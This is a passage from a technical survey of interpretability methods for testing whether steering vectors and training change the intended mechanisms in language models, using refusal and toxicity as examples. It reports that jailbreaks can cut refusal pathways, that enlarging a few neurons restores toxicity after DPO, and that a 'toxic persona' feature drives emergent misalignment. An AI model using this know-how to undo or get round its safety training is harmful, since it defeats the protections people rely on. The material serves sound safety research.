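(0.8 × 1.5) + (0.5 × 1.2) = 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8

When the developer holds R at its baseline, only the effect of 0.6 through C remains. One third of the total effect (0.6/1.8) therefore bypasses the intended chain.

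A graph that omits C can still predict the total effect correctly. If the developer estimated the strength of the arrow from R to the score by dividing the total effect by the change in R, they would get 1.8/0.8 = 2.25, and the graph would predict a total of 0.8 × 2.25 = 1.8. But it would also predict no remaining effect when they hold R fixed, so the developer would find the error in step 3.

The share of the effect that bypasses R depends on the scale used to measure it. In log-odds, the full effect is 1.8 and the part that bypasses R is 0.6, or one third. If the model refuses 5% of the time without the vector, adding 1.8 raises this to about 24% and adding 0.6 raises it to about 9%, so only a fifth of the effect in percentage points bypasses R. Starting from 50%, the same log-odds changes give a share of about two fifths. The developer should therefore choose the scale before the test,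 and log-odds are usually the better choice because separate influences are more likely to add up on that scale.

The push can have the same total effect in two models that still behave differently on new prompts. Model A below is the one just described. In model B, the push raises R by only 0.2 but C by 1.25.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect through R | 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 |
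| Effect through C | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 |
| Total on familiar prompts | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total if H no longer raises R | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Total if H no longer raises C | 1.2 | 0.3 |

A jailbreak that stops H from raising R removes two thirds of the vector's effect in model A but only a sixth in model B. A role-play prompt that stops H from raising C removes more of the effect in model B. The developer could not predict either result from the total effect on familiar prompts, but could predict both from step 3, which leaves an effect of 0.6 in model A and 1.5 in model B.

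### Patches that work through dormant pathways

To hold R fixed, the developer overwrites a direction they believe represents R. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that overwriting a direction can have the expected effect even if the model does not normally use that direction.

The simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output ignores h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so the output comes entirely from h₃.

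Suppose the input is 1, which gives hidden values of (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches in values from a run with an input of 5. Patching h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. But patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ also changes the output to 5. The two runs differ by 4 in h₁, and this patch adds half of that difference to both h₁ and h₂. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch leaves h₃ unchanged and instead uses the difference in h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally inactive.

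Makelov and colleagues then looked for this problem in GPT-2 on the names task. They used distributed alignment search to find two directions for the order of the two names. One was in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the other was in the residual stream after that layer. They repeated each patch without the direction's inert part, which the components reading the direction ignore.

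| Patch | Fall in the correct name's lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model scores the wrong name higher on average. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its inert part is removed, while the residual stream direction loses little. Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching the MLP direction creates a pathway that the model does not normally use.

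Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about distributed representations. They applied the same check to h₃ in the copying network. Because the output depends on both h₂ and h₃, the check counts part of the h₃ direction as inert. Without that part, patching moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The h₃ direction therefore fails the check, even though it is the only one that both sides accept as correct.

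They also argue that if the direction found switches only 4.2% of answers, the search for it failed, since their own studies often reach much higher rates, such as about 85% for a simple reasoning task. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the correct name's lead, because several components may contribute to the same function and none may be able to switch the answer alone.

The reply shows that removing the inert part is not a reliable test by itself, but it does not account for the result for the whole MLP. Replacing all of that MLP's values with those from the other prompt slightly increased the correct name's lead, so the MLP's normal output does not favour the wrong name. The MLP could contain two signals that cancel, but Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because the same pattern would have to exist in many MLPs. A developer who finds R inside an MLP or attention head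 should therefore also patch the whole component. If that has no effect, a large effect from one direction inside the component is weak evidence for the chain.

Steering is more prone to this problem than patching. A patch can move an activation only as far as two real prompts differ along the chosen direction, while a steering vector can add any amount in any direction, including directions along which real prompts hardly vary. State D in graph 2 is a pathway of this kind, since ordinary requests never raise it.

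### Components that compensate

When a developer removes or restores a signal, other parts of the network may respond. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on unrelated prompts. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally push down the leading answer, pushed it down less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution to the answer.

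Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation when single attention heads were removed on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, sometimes exceeding the head's original contribution. They attributed part of it, possibly 30%, to normalisation. Before calculating the scores for the next token, the model divides the activation vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector, so the remaining components affect the scores more. They doubted that compensation as a whole has a single explanation.

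Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components always oppose another component in proportion to its signal, so removing the signal also removes the opposition. Suppose one component adds 2 to a score and another subtracts 0.5 for each unit of that contribution, leaving a total of 1. Removing the first component lowers the score by 1 instead of 2, so half of the loss appears to have been repaired even though no other component has switched on to compensate.

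They tested this by varying a signal instead of deleting it. In four models that judged statements true or false, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers moved these neurons between their values for the true and false versions of a statement, and measured how much each of 81 later directions contributed to the correct answer:

contribution = baseline + γλ

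λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons carry no information about the answer, and −1 when they favour the wrong answer. A negative slope γ indicates a counterweight. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two values in between, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A component that switched on only after a loss should have produced a bend rather than a straight line. These proportions may not apply to other components or tasks, because Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words about truth.

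How to interpret step 3 depends on which account is right. A fixed counterweight to R is part of R's normal influence, so holding R at its baseline correctly removes the effects of both. But if a backup switches on because R has not risen, some of the remaining 0.6 would not occur in an ordinary steered run, and the bypass would look too large. A developer could check for this by holding R at several values between its baseline and its steered value. In the numerical example, the score should rise by 1.5 for each unit of R, and a change in slope near the baseline would suggest a backup.

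### Activations outside their normal range

The responses that Ahmad and colleagues measured were also linear only within a limited range, and levelled off when the neurons were pushed beyond their value for the opposite answer. A developer who measures the links of a chain with small pushes therefore cannot assume that tripling the vector's strength will triple its effect.

One control is to scale the steering vector to the size of changes that occur naturally. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) measures how far an activation moves between a correct prompt and a shuffled version of it, then rescales the steering vector to that length. For refusal, the developer could use the distance between the activations for two requests that differ only in harmfulness. If the vector works only at five times that distance, it may be acting through a mechanism that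 real requests do not trigger.

Even a small push can move an activation outside the normal range if natural activations lie on a curve. Suppose two opposite points on a circle, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), represent two concepts. A straight path between them passes through (0, 0), where no natural activation lies. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares straight paths with paths that follow the surface where natural activations lie. If the two kinds of path have different effects, some of the straight path's effect may come from the unnatural activations it passes through.

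### What a random vector rules out

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so a developer needs to know how much of the effect is specific to the steering vector. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tested this with prompts containing sequences of moves around either a grid or a ring, which the model had to continue. Adding a grid-minus-ring vector to ring prompts recovered about 45% of the difference between the two kinds of run. Reversing the vector reversed the effect. Random vectors of the same length and vectors built the same way after shuffling the labels had almost no effect.

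Shuffled labels are a stricter control than random vectors. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* reports that vectors built from differences between average activations had almost twice the local effect on the model's output scores as random vectors of the same length. Many vectors built from real text may therefore do better than random ones, whatever concept they represent, so a developer should also compare the refusal vector with vectors for unrelated concepts.

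### Vectors that change several concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that look separate in data can also be steered separately. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, most sparse autoencoder features tracked only one of these concepts. The researchers then set the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum value and used classifiers at the final layer to measure how each concept changed.

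Steering one concept often changed several others. The score was the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on unrelated ones, so a score below 1 means that the unintended effects add up to more than the intended one. Average scores for different autoencoders ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, though some individual features scored much higher. Steering pushed the features far above their natural values, so some of the unintended effects may come from unusual activations.

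The sum of two features' separate effects almost exactly predicted the effect of steering them together, with an R² of at least 0.98. So the features did not interact, but each still changed several concepts. Even if a developer shows that the vectors for harmfulness and rudeness don't interact, steering with the harmfulness vector may still change rudeness.

In a much broader study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) also found that side effects are common. They steered three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters towards about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness, using five steering strengths. Another model scored the answers, about 128,000 per steered model, for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours they tested showed a reliable side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25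 points. Steering with random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

Many of these side effects reflect one broad shift between elaborate and terse answers, which explains about 64% of the variation. A developer who finds twenty side effects may therefore have found only a few separate changes.

The side effects between two behaviours are often asymmetric. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two vectors is symmetric, so it can't predict both effects correctly. Similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also did not correlate positively with its measured effect on refusal, so a developer can't establish that a vector is safe by checking that it is dissimilar to the refusal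 direction.

### How well steering works now

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and further training, on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. For up to 500 concepts, a language model gave the answers separate scores from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, their relevance to the instruction and their fluency. Other tests covered knowledge, mathematics, bias and jailbreaks.

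A-PSR, a steering method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the larger model. It also worsened side effects by 0.12, averaged over eleven measures on a common scale. No activation-steering method had a stronger effect than a prompt written for the concept without also having worse side effects. Within most methods, side effects grew with the strength of the intervention.

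Yang and colleagues also built the interventions with English examples and tested them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

| Method | Gain in concept expression: English | Other languages | Loss of relevance: English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
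| Difference between average activations | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The third method is the one Arditi and colleagues used to build their refusal vector. It had the same effect on the concept in the new languages as in English, but the steered model's answers lost more than twice as much relevance, so a developer who measured only the concept would have missed the damage. FLAS, which uses a trained network to move the activation towards a described concept, lost more than half of its effect in the new languages. Of the 13 methods with a clear effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the new languages.

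The concepts came from a list of sparse autoencoder features, and refusal may be easier or harder to steer than a typical concept from that list. Both models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. The benchmark measures total effects and side effects but does not hold any mediator fixed, so its scores cannot show which causal path an intervention acted through.

### Why the same vector works on some prompts and not others

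*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* offers an explanation for some of this variation. It measures a concept by the probability of words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push v, the change in that probability is approximately

σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

J is the matrix of derivatives that converts a change in the activation into changes in the next-token scores, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation Corr weight each token by its current probability. The factors have separate meanings:

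- Causal capacity, σ(Jv), is how strongly the push changes the output scores at all.
- Concept responsiveness, σ(r), is how much room the context leaves for the concept's words to gain or lose probability.
- Concept alignment, Corr(r, Jv), is how well the changes favour those words over others.

Responsiveness is easiest to see when only two next words are possible. If a steering vector raises the log-odds of the refusal word by 0.4, the word's probability rises from 50% to about 60% in one context, but from 1% to only about 1.5% in another. The same vector changes the probability much less in the second context because the word was already unlikely there.

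To test the formula, the researchers measured the factors for 50 concepts on 16,000 passages in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then steered the models. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering could suppress the concept it was supposed to promote.

Alignment depends heavily on position and context. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a vector for green at the word "green" had 3.2 times the estimated effect on the answer "green" of adding it at the final word, although the final word had the highest capacity. When the researchers calculated the best direction for a concept in one context and applied it in another, it had on average no more than 40% of the alignment of the direction calculated for the new context.

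These factors can help a developer interpret step 7. If the refusal vector has less effect on new prompts, a link in the chain may have failed, or refusal words may have too low a probability for the vector to change it much. Measuring log-odds helps when the probability is low. But the formula only covers the vector's effect on output words, so it cannot replace step 3. A vector that directly promotes "cannot" could score highly on all three factors without changing the model's estimate of harm.

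The researchers also built better steering vectors by restricting linear classifiers to the directions with the most capacity. Median steering scores improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, but classification accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. However, the improved vectors often did only about as well as simple differences between average activations.

### Predicting an effect before running the test

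The closest published work to step 1 is the forecasting method of Ong and colleagues. They first recorded activations while the models wrote ordinary, unsteered answers. From these they fitted a matrix W that predicts a later layer's activation from an earlier one, and a linear classifier r_j that reads behaviour j from the later layer. For a steering vector v_i, the forecast is

predicted effect on behaviour j = r_j · (W v_i)

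They then compared the forecasts with the measured side effects. Among the strongest tenth of predicted effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was much less accurate at ranking the effects. The rank correlation between forecasts and measurements was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.79 to 0.91 between two halves of the measured data. Using the actual change in activations instead of W made little difference, so most of the error came from the classifiers.

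This prediction is checked in the network, but W is a regression between two layers, not a concept graph. Because it has no named variables between those layers, it can correctly predict that a harmfulness vector will increase refusals without indicating whether the effect passes through R.

Researchers have carried out most of the other steps, though usually in separate studies:

| Step | What researchers have done | What remains a proposal |
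|---|---|---|
| Predict the effect | Ong and colleagues forecast side effects from unsteered text | Predicting the size of an effect from a learned concept graph |
| Measure the total effect | Standard in steering studies | |
| Hold the mediator fixed | Ahmad and colleagues changed one set of neurons, then overwrote later directions in the altered model | Holding a named concept at its baseline while a steering vector is active |
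| Check side effects | Yang and colleagues and Ong and colleagues measured many at once | Comparing them with the side effects that a graph predicts |
| Vary the strength | Common, including in both of those studies | |
| Compare with random vectors | *Belief or Circuitry?* also shuffled the labels | |
| Use new kinds of prompt | Yang and colleagues changed the language | Choosing prompts that should break a particular link |

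No published study appears to have used the arrows of a learned concept graph to predict the size of an intervention's effect and then checked that prediction inside the network. Deng, Hu and colleagues came fairly close. They swapped groups of correlated features and got the capital city they expected, but they predicted which answer would appear, not how much each arrow would contribute. Interchange interventions and attribution graphs also yield testable predictions, but not from a graph learned from data. A developer could attempt the missing experiment with existing tools by fitting a graph on one set of prompts, writing down numbers like the 1.8 and 0.6 above, and then steering the model on another set, both with R free and with R held fixed.

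## Testing whether training changed the intended mechanism

A developer can remove a steering vector and get the original model back, but training changes many weights at once, so there is no single vector to remove. Suppose the developer trains the chat model on harmful requests paired with refusals, hoping that refusal will depend more strongly on the model's estimate of harm. Training might achieve that, or it might instead raise the estimate itself or teach the model to refuse any request that contains a weapon word.

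Training can also change the direction that represents a variable. Suppose the direction for harm was (1, 0) before training and is (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. A request with a harm value of 2 now has the activation (1.6, 1.2), and a developer who still measures harm along (1, 0) gets 1.6. They would conclude that training had lowered the harm estimate by a fifth, when only its direction had changed. A developer who reuses a causal graph from before training may therefore measure its variables along the wrong directions, even if its arrows are still right.

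### From the old model to the new one and back

The test has four steps:

1. Describe both models' activations with the same features, and check whether each feature has the same meaning and direction in both.
2. Estimate the edges between those features in each model, using the same prompts, and list the edges that changed.
3. Transplant the changed part into the old model and see whether the new behaviour follows.
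4. Restore the old version of that part in the new model and see whether the behaviour disappears.

For step 2, *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) scores edges using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. These scores vary between prompt samples, so the developer should repeat the search on the old model with different samples and count only changes larger than this variation.

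Transplants can separate two of the explanations above. Suppose that training raises the estimate of harm for a request from 1 to 1.5. Each unit of the estimate adds 1.2 to the refusal score in the old model's later layers and 2 in the new model's. The developer can run each model's later layers with each model's estimate:

| | Old estimate (1) | New estimate (1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Old later layers | 1.2 | 1.8 |
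| New later layers | 2.0 | 3.0 |

Training raised the score by 1.8. The higher harm estimate alone accounts for 0.6 and the stronger response alone for 0.8, while the remaining 0.4 appears only when both changes are present. A developer who wanted only a stronger response would learn that training had also made the model judge the same request as more harmful.

If training strengthened two routes to refusal and either is enough by itself, steps 3 and 4 can give conflicting results for the same reason that denoising and noising can.

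### Crosscoders

After a short round of training, a sparse autoencoder trained on the old model may still describe the new one well. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, continue training the old autoencoder on the new model and track how its features change. A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, learns one dictionary for both models from the start. On a given text, each feature has a single value f_i but two directions, one for each model. Training minimises

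‖h_old − ĥ_old‖² + ‖h_new − ĥ_new‖² + λ Σ_i f_i (‖d_i,old‖ + ‖d_i,new‖)

Here d_i is the direction that feature i adds to a model's reconstruction ĥ. If only the new model uses a feature, the penalty shrinks d_i,old to zero. Comparing the lengths of d_i,old and d_i,new therefore sorts features into old-only, new-only and shared.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it came from. Each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive features, most of which the researchers could not readily interpret. Nearly all the shared features pointed in the same direction in both models. For a few thousand, the two directions had little or negative correlation, which may mean that Claude 3 Sonnet uses a concept from the base model in a new way.

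The same method can compare more than two models. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) applies it to a series of snapshots from a model's original training to follow features as they emerge.

### Features that wrongly look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the new model.

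Complete shrinkage can make a concept look new in a crosscoder even though the old model already had it. Suppose a concept contributes 0.4 to the old model's activation and 2 to the new model's. With a latent activation of f = 1 and a sparsity penalty weight of λ = 1, the best decoder length for a contribution of a is a − 0.5, or zero if a is below 0.5. The crosscoder therefore gives the concept a length of 1.5 in the new model and 0 in the old one.

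The other is latent decoupling. If a concept has a value of 2 and a direction of length 1 in both models, the penalty for a shared feature is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The total penalty for one old-only feature and one new-only feature that are always active together is also 2 + 2 = 4, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature.

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues calculate how much of a feature's new-model direction best explains each model's activations:

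ν = β_old / β_new

Here β is the best multiple of the direction for that model. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They also calculate the ratio separately for what the crosscoder misses, where shrinkage shows up, and for what it reconstructs, where decoupling shows up.

In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that appeared chat-only failed this check. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of texts and does not penalise feature lengths, largely avoided both errors. Some of its chat-only features respond to specific reasons to refuse, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks that stereotype a group.

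Minder and colleagues then added the crosscoder's chat-model features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over whole answers, and 78% over nine tokens at the start. On those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked features closed 50% of the gap and the other half only 6%, so the ranking identifies features that contribute to the difference between the models' predictions.

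But the experiment used the chat model's later layers, so it fills in only the bottom row of the table above and does not show that the base model would behave like the chat model if it had these features. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did. The crosscoder also cannot distinguish a concept that training created from an old one that is now active on different texts, which is what we need to determine in the refusal example.

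### Features that wrongly look shared

Crosscoders can also err in the opposite direction. A shared feature reduces the error in two models at once. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues argue in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive features therefore have to cover more to be included in a limited dictionary. In their comparisons, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often mixed unrelated topics. Reserving some features as shared and penalizing them less made the exclusive ones easier to interpret.

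*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes the same bias towards shared features. Anthropic compares the result to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation", which hides the fact that English has no exact equivalent. Anthropic's solution is a dictionary with separate sections for shared features and features exclusive to one model.

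The bias is worst when training changes very little, because a small change barely affects the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a term for the difference between the models:

‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ_i f_i (d_i,new − d_i,old)‖²

The sum leaves out features reserved as shared, so only the others can explain what changed. The researchers tested the method on ten models trained to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking. They judged that it found a relevant feature in all ten, compared with six for an earlier design and four or five for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. When they compared a model with an identical copy, no feature looked exclusive to either one, and the relative lengths all fell between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal.

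The count of ten out of ten is generous because one model had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers, and steering with its feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts. In the base model, the same feature encouraged talk of animals in general. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also caution that nobody has established whether crosscoder features reflect real differences in mechanism or more superficial differences in representation.

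### Training that bypassed toxicity without removing it

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies how preference training makes GPT-2 Medium less toxic. The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred continuation in each pair relative to the other, while discouraging large departures from the original model. After training on up to 24,576 pairs, the model's average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

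Before training, some of the model's MLP neurons promoted toxic words when active. Each neuron has a key, which determines when it is active, and a value vector, which it then adds to the residual stream. Training barely changed the toxic neurons, and every set of weights in the new model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old version. But the toxic neurons were less active after training because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the activations away from the region that triggers them.

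Those tiny changes mostly pointed in the opposite direction to the shift they caused. GPT-2's inactive neurons have slightly negative activations, so each one adds a small multiple of its value vector with the sign reversed. If 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training changes each one's value vector by −0.01 along some direction, together they shift the output by 1,000 × (−0.1) × (−0.01) = +1 in that direction.

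Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic neurons by ten to show that the model still had the capacity for toxicity after training. Toxicity returned to 0.458, with no loss of fluency. This is good evidence that training suppressed the capacity without removing it, and it helps explain why some trained models are easy to jailbreak. It is weaker evidence about how training reduced toxicity. Training had not shrunk those keys, so enlarging them did not reverse what training did. Enlarging them could have raised toxicity even if most of the drop had come from other neurons.

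Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, ran the missing transplant in four models. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each old model to their average activations after training. They then did the same for four groups of neurons, which together contain every MLP neuron whose change lowered the toxic signal. The figures are toxicity scores:

| Model | Before training | After training | Old model, 256 neurons changed | Old model, four groups changed |
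|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of the toxicity reduction in GPT-2 and only about 2.5% in Gemma. The link that Lee and colleagues found is real, but most of the reduction occurs through other pathways.

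The four groups reproduce most of the reduction or exceed it. But between 52% and 58% of all MLP neurons lowered the toxic signal, so the groups are not a compact mechanism. Training changed the remaining neurons in ways that raised the signal. The transplant leaves out those changes, which probably explains why two of the old models became less toxic than the trained ones.

### A persona that spread misbehaviour

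Training can also spread a behaviour far beyond its examples. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained versions of the model on 6,000 examples of either correct or incorrect answers in code and in subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, then tested each version on 44 questions.

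They used one sparse autoencoder, trained on GPT-4o's middle layer, for both the old and the new models. Their search had four stages:

1. Record each feature's average activation on the 44 questions before and after training.
2. Rank the 2.1 million features by how much they increased, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer with each one, and keep the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
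4. Interpret those ten from the texts that activate them most.

The strongest feature was "toxic persona", which is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced such answers. The size of its increase separated every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined from every aligned one. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, but the 44 questions still revealed no misalignment. The researchers propose using such features as an early warning.

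These experiments correspond to steps 3 and 4, except that the researchers chose how much of the feature to add or subtract based on the effect it had. Subtracting a large multiple can push the feature well below its original level. To measure how much of the misalignment passes through the persona, a researcher would have to restore the feature to its exact value in the old model on the same text, then count the misaligned answers that remain.

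Other results from Wang and colleagues suggest that many would. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas steering with a sarcasm feature did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mixture of bad behaviours seen in any trained model.

More training could undo the misalignment. After 35 steps on secure code, a model that had learned misalignment from insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, but that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the general misbehaviour without fully reversing the original training.

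Later studies support the role of persona features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered four open-weight models and found that single features could produce misalignment rates of up to 62%. Subtracting features from misaligned models brought their misalignment rates almost back to the original levels. Training also suppressed features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant, so a search that ranks features only by how much they increase would miss part of the change.

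Kassem and colleagues also found a misalignment feature and a separate refusal feature. Adding the refusal feature made models refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with jailbreaks. Training on bad advice had therefore changed refusal as well, though nobody intended it to.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as fairly easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for, it was common enough to measure, and the training was brief. When they ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic persona features were still among the top 100. But they would have needed a test for the misbehaviour to decide which of those 100 mattered.

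### When two models share a mechanism

Developers may also want to show that training left a mechanism unchanged. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes treating two explanations as equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. It tests for equivalence without requiring the explanations to be written down. The test creates variants of each model by altering components outside the circuit for a task, which should leave the mechanism intact. It then checks whether a variant's activations are closer to those of the model it came from than to those of the other model, up to a linear transformation.

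If the two models share a mechanism, the parent should be the closer match only about half the time. Each of n rounds makes one comparison for each model, and s counts the comparisons that the parent wins:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

With 20 rounds, 22 wins out of 40 give a congruity of 0.9, while 38 wins give 0.1. On the names task, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models.

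The paper also proves limits on how far apart two mechanisms can be. If D is the distance between them and d is the difference between the models' representations, then

(d − s′)/(L + 1) ≤ D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d + s′ + 2ω

L measures how much a small change in the circuit can alter the representations, and ω is the information lost by comparing representations instead of circuits. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each explanation can vary. A vague explanation has many implementations, so similar representations are weak evidence that two vague explanations match. The allowance s′ includes the difference between the two models' outputs.

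That allowance is a problem for comparisons before and after training, because training is supposed to change the outputs. With d = 4, s′ = 1 and L = 1, the mechanisms must be at least 1.5 apart. If the outputs differ enough that s′ = 5, the lower limit is negative, so it rules nothing out. The developer could reduce s′ by using only requests that both models refuse about equally often.

Even then, high congruity would be weak evidence. A trained model usually stays close to its parent, as in GPT-2, where the similarities were 0.99, and the variants might differ from the parent more than the trained model does. A small change could still have altered which mechanism produces refusals. Swapping the estimate of harm between the two models is a more direct test. If training changed only the response to harm, replacing the new model's estimate with the old one should leave its refusals unchanged,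 on jailbreaks as well as plain requests.
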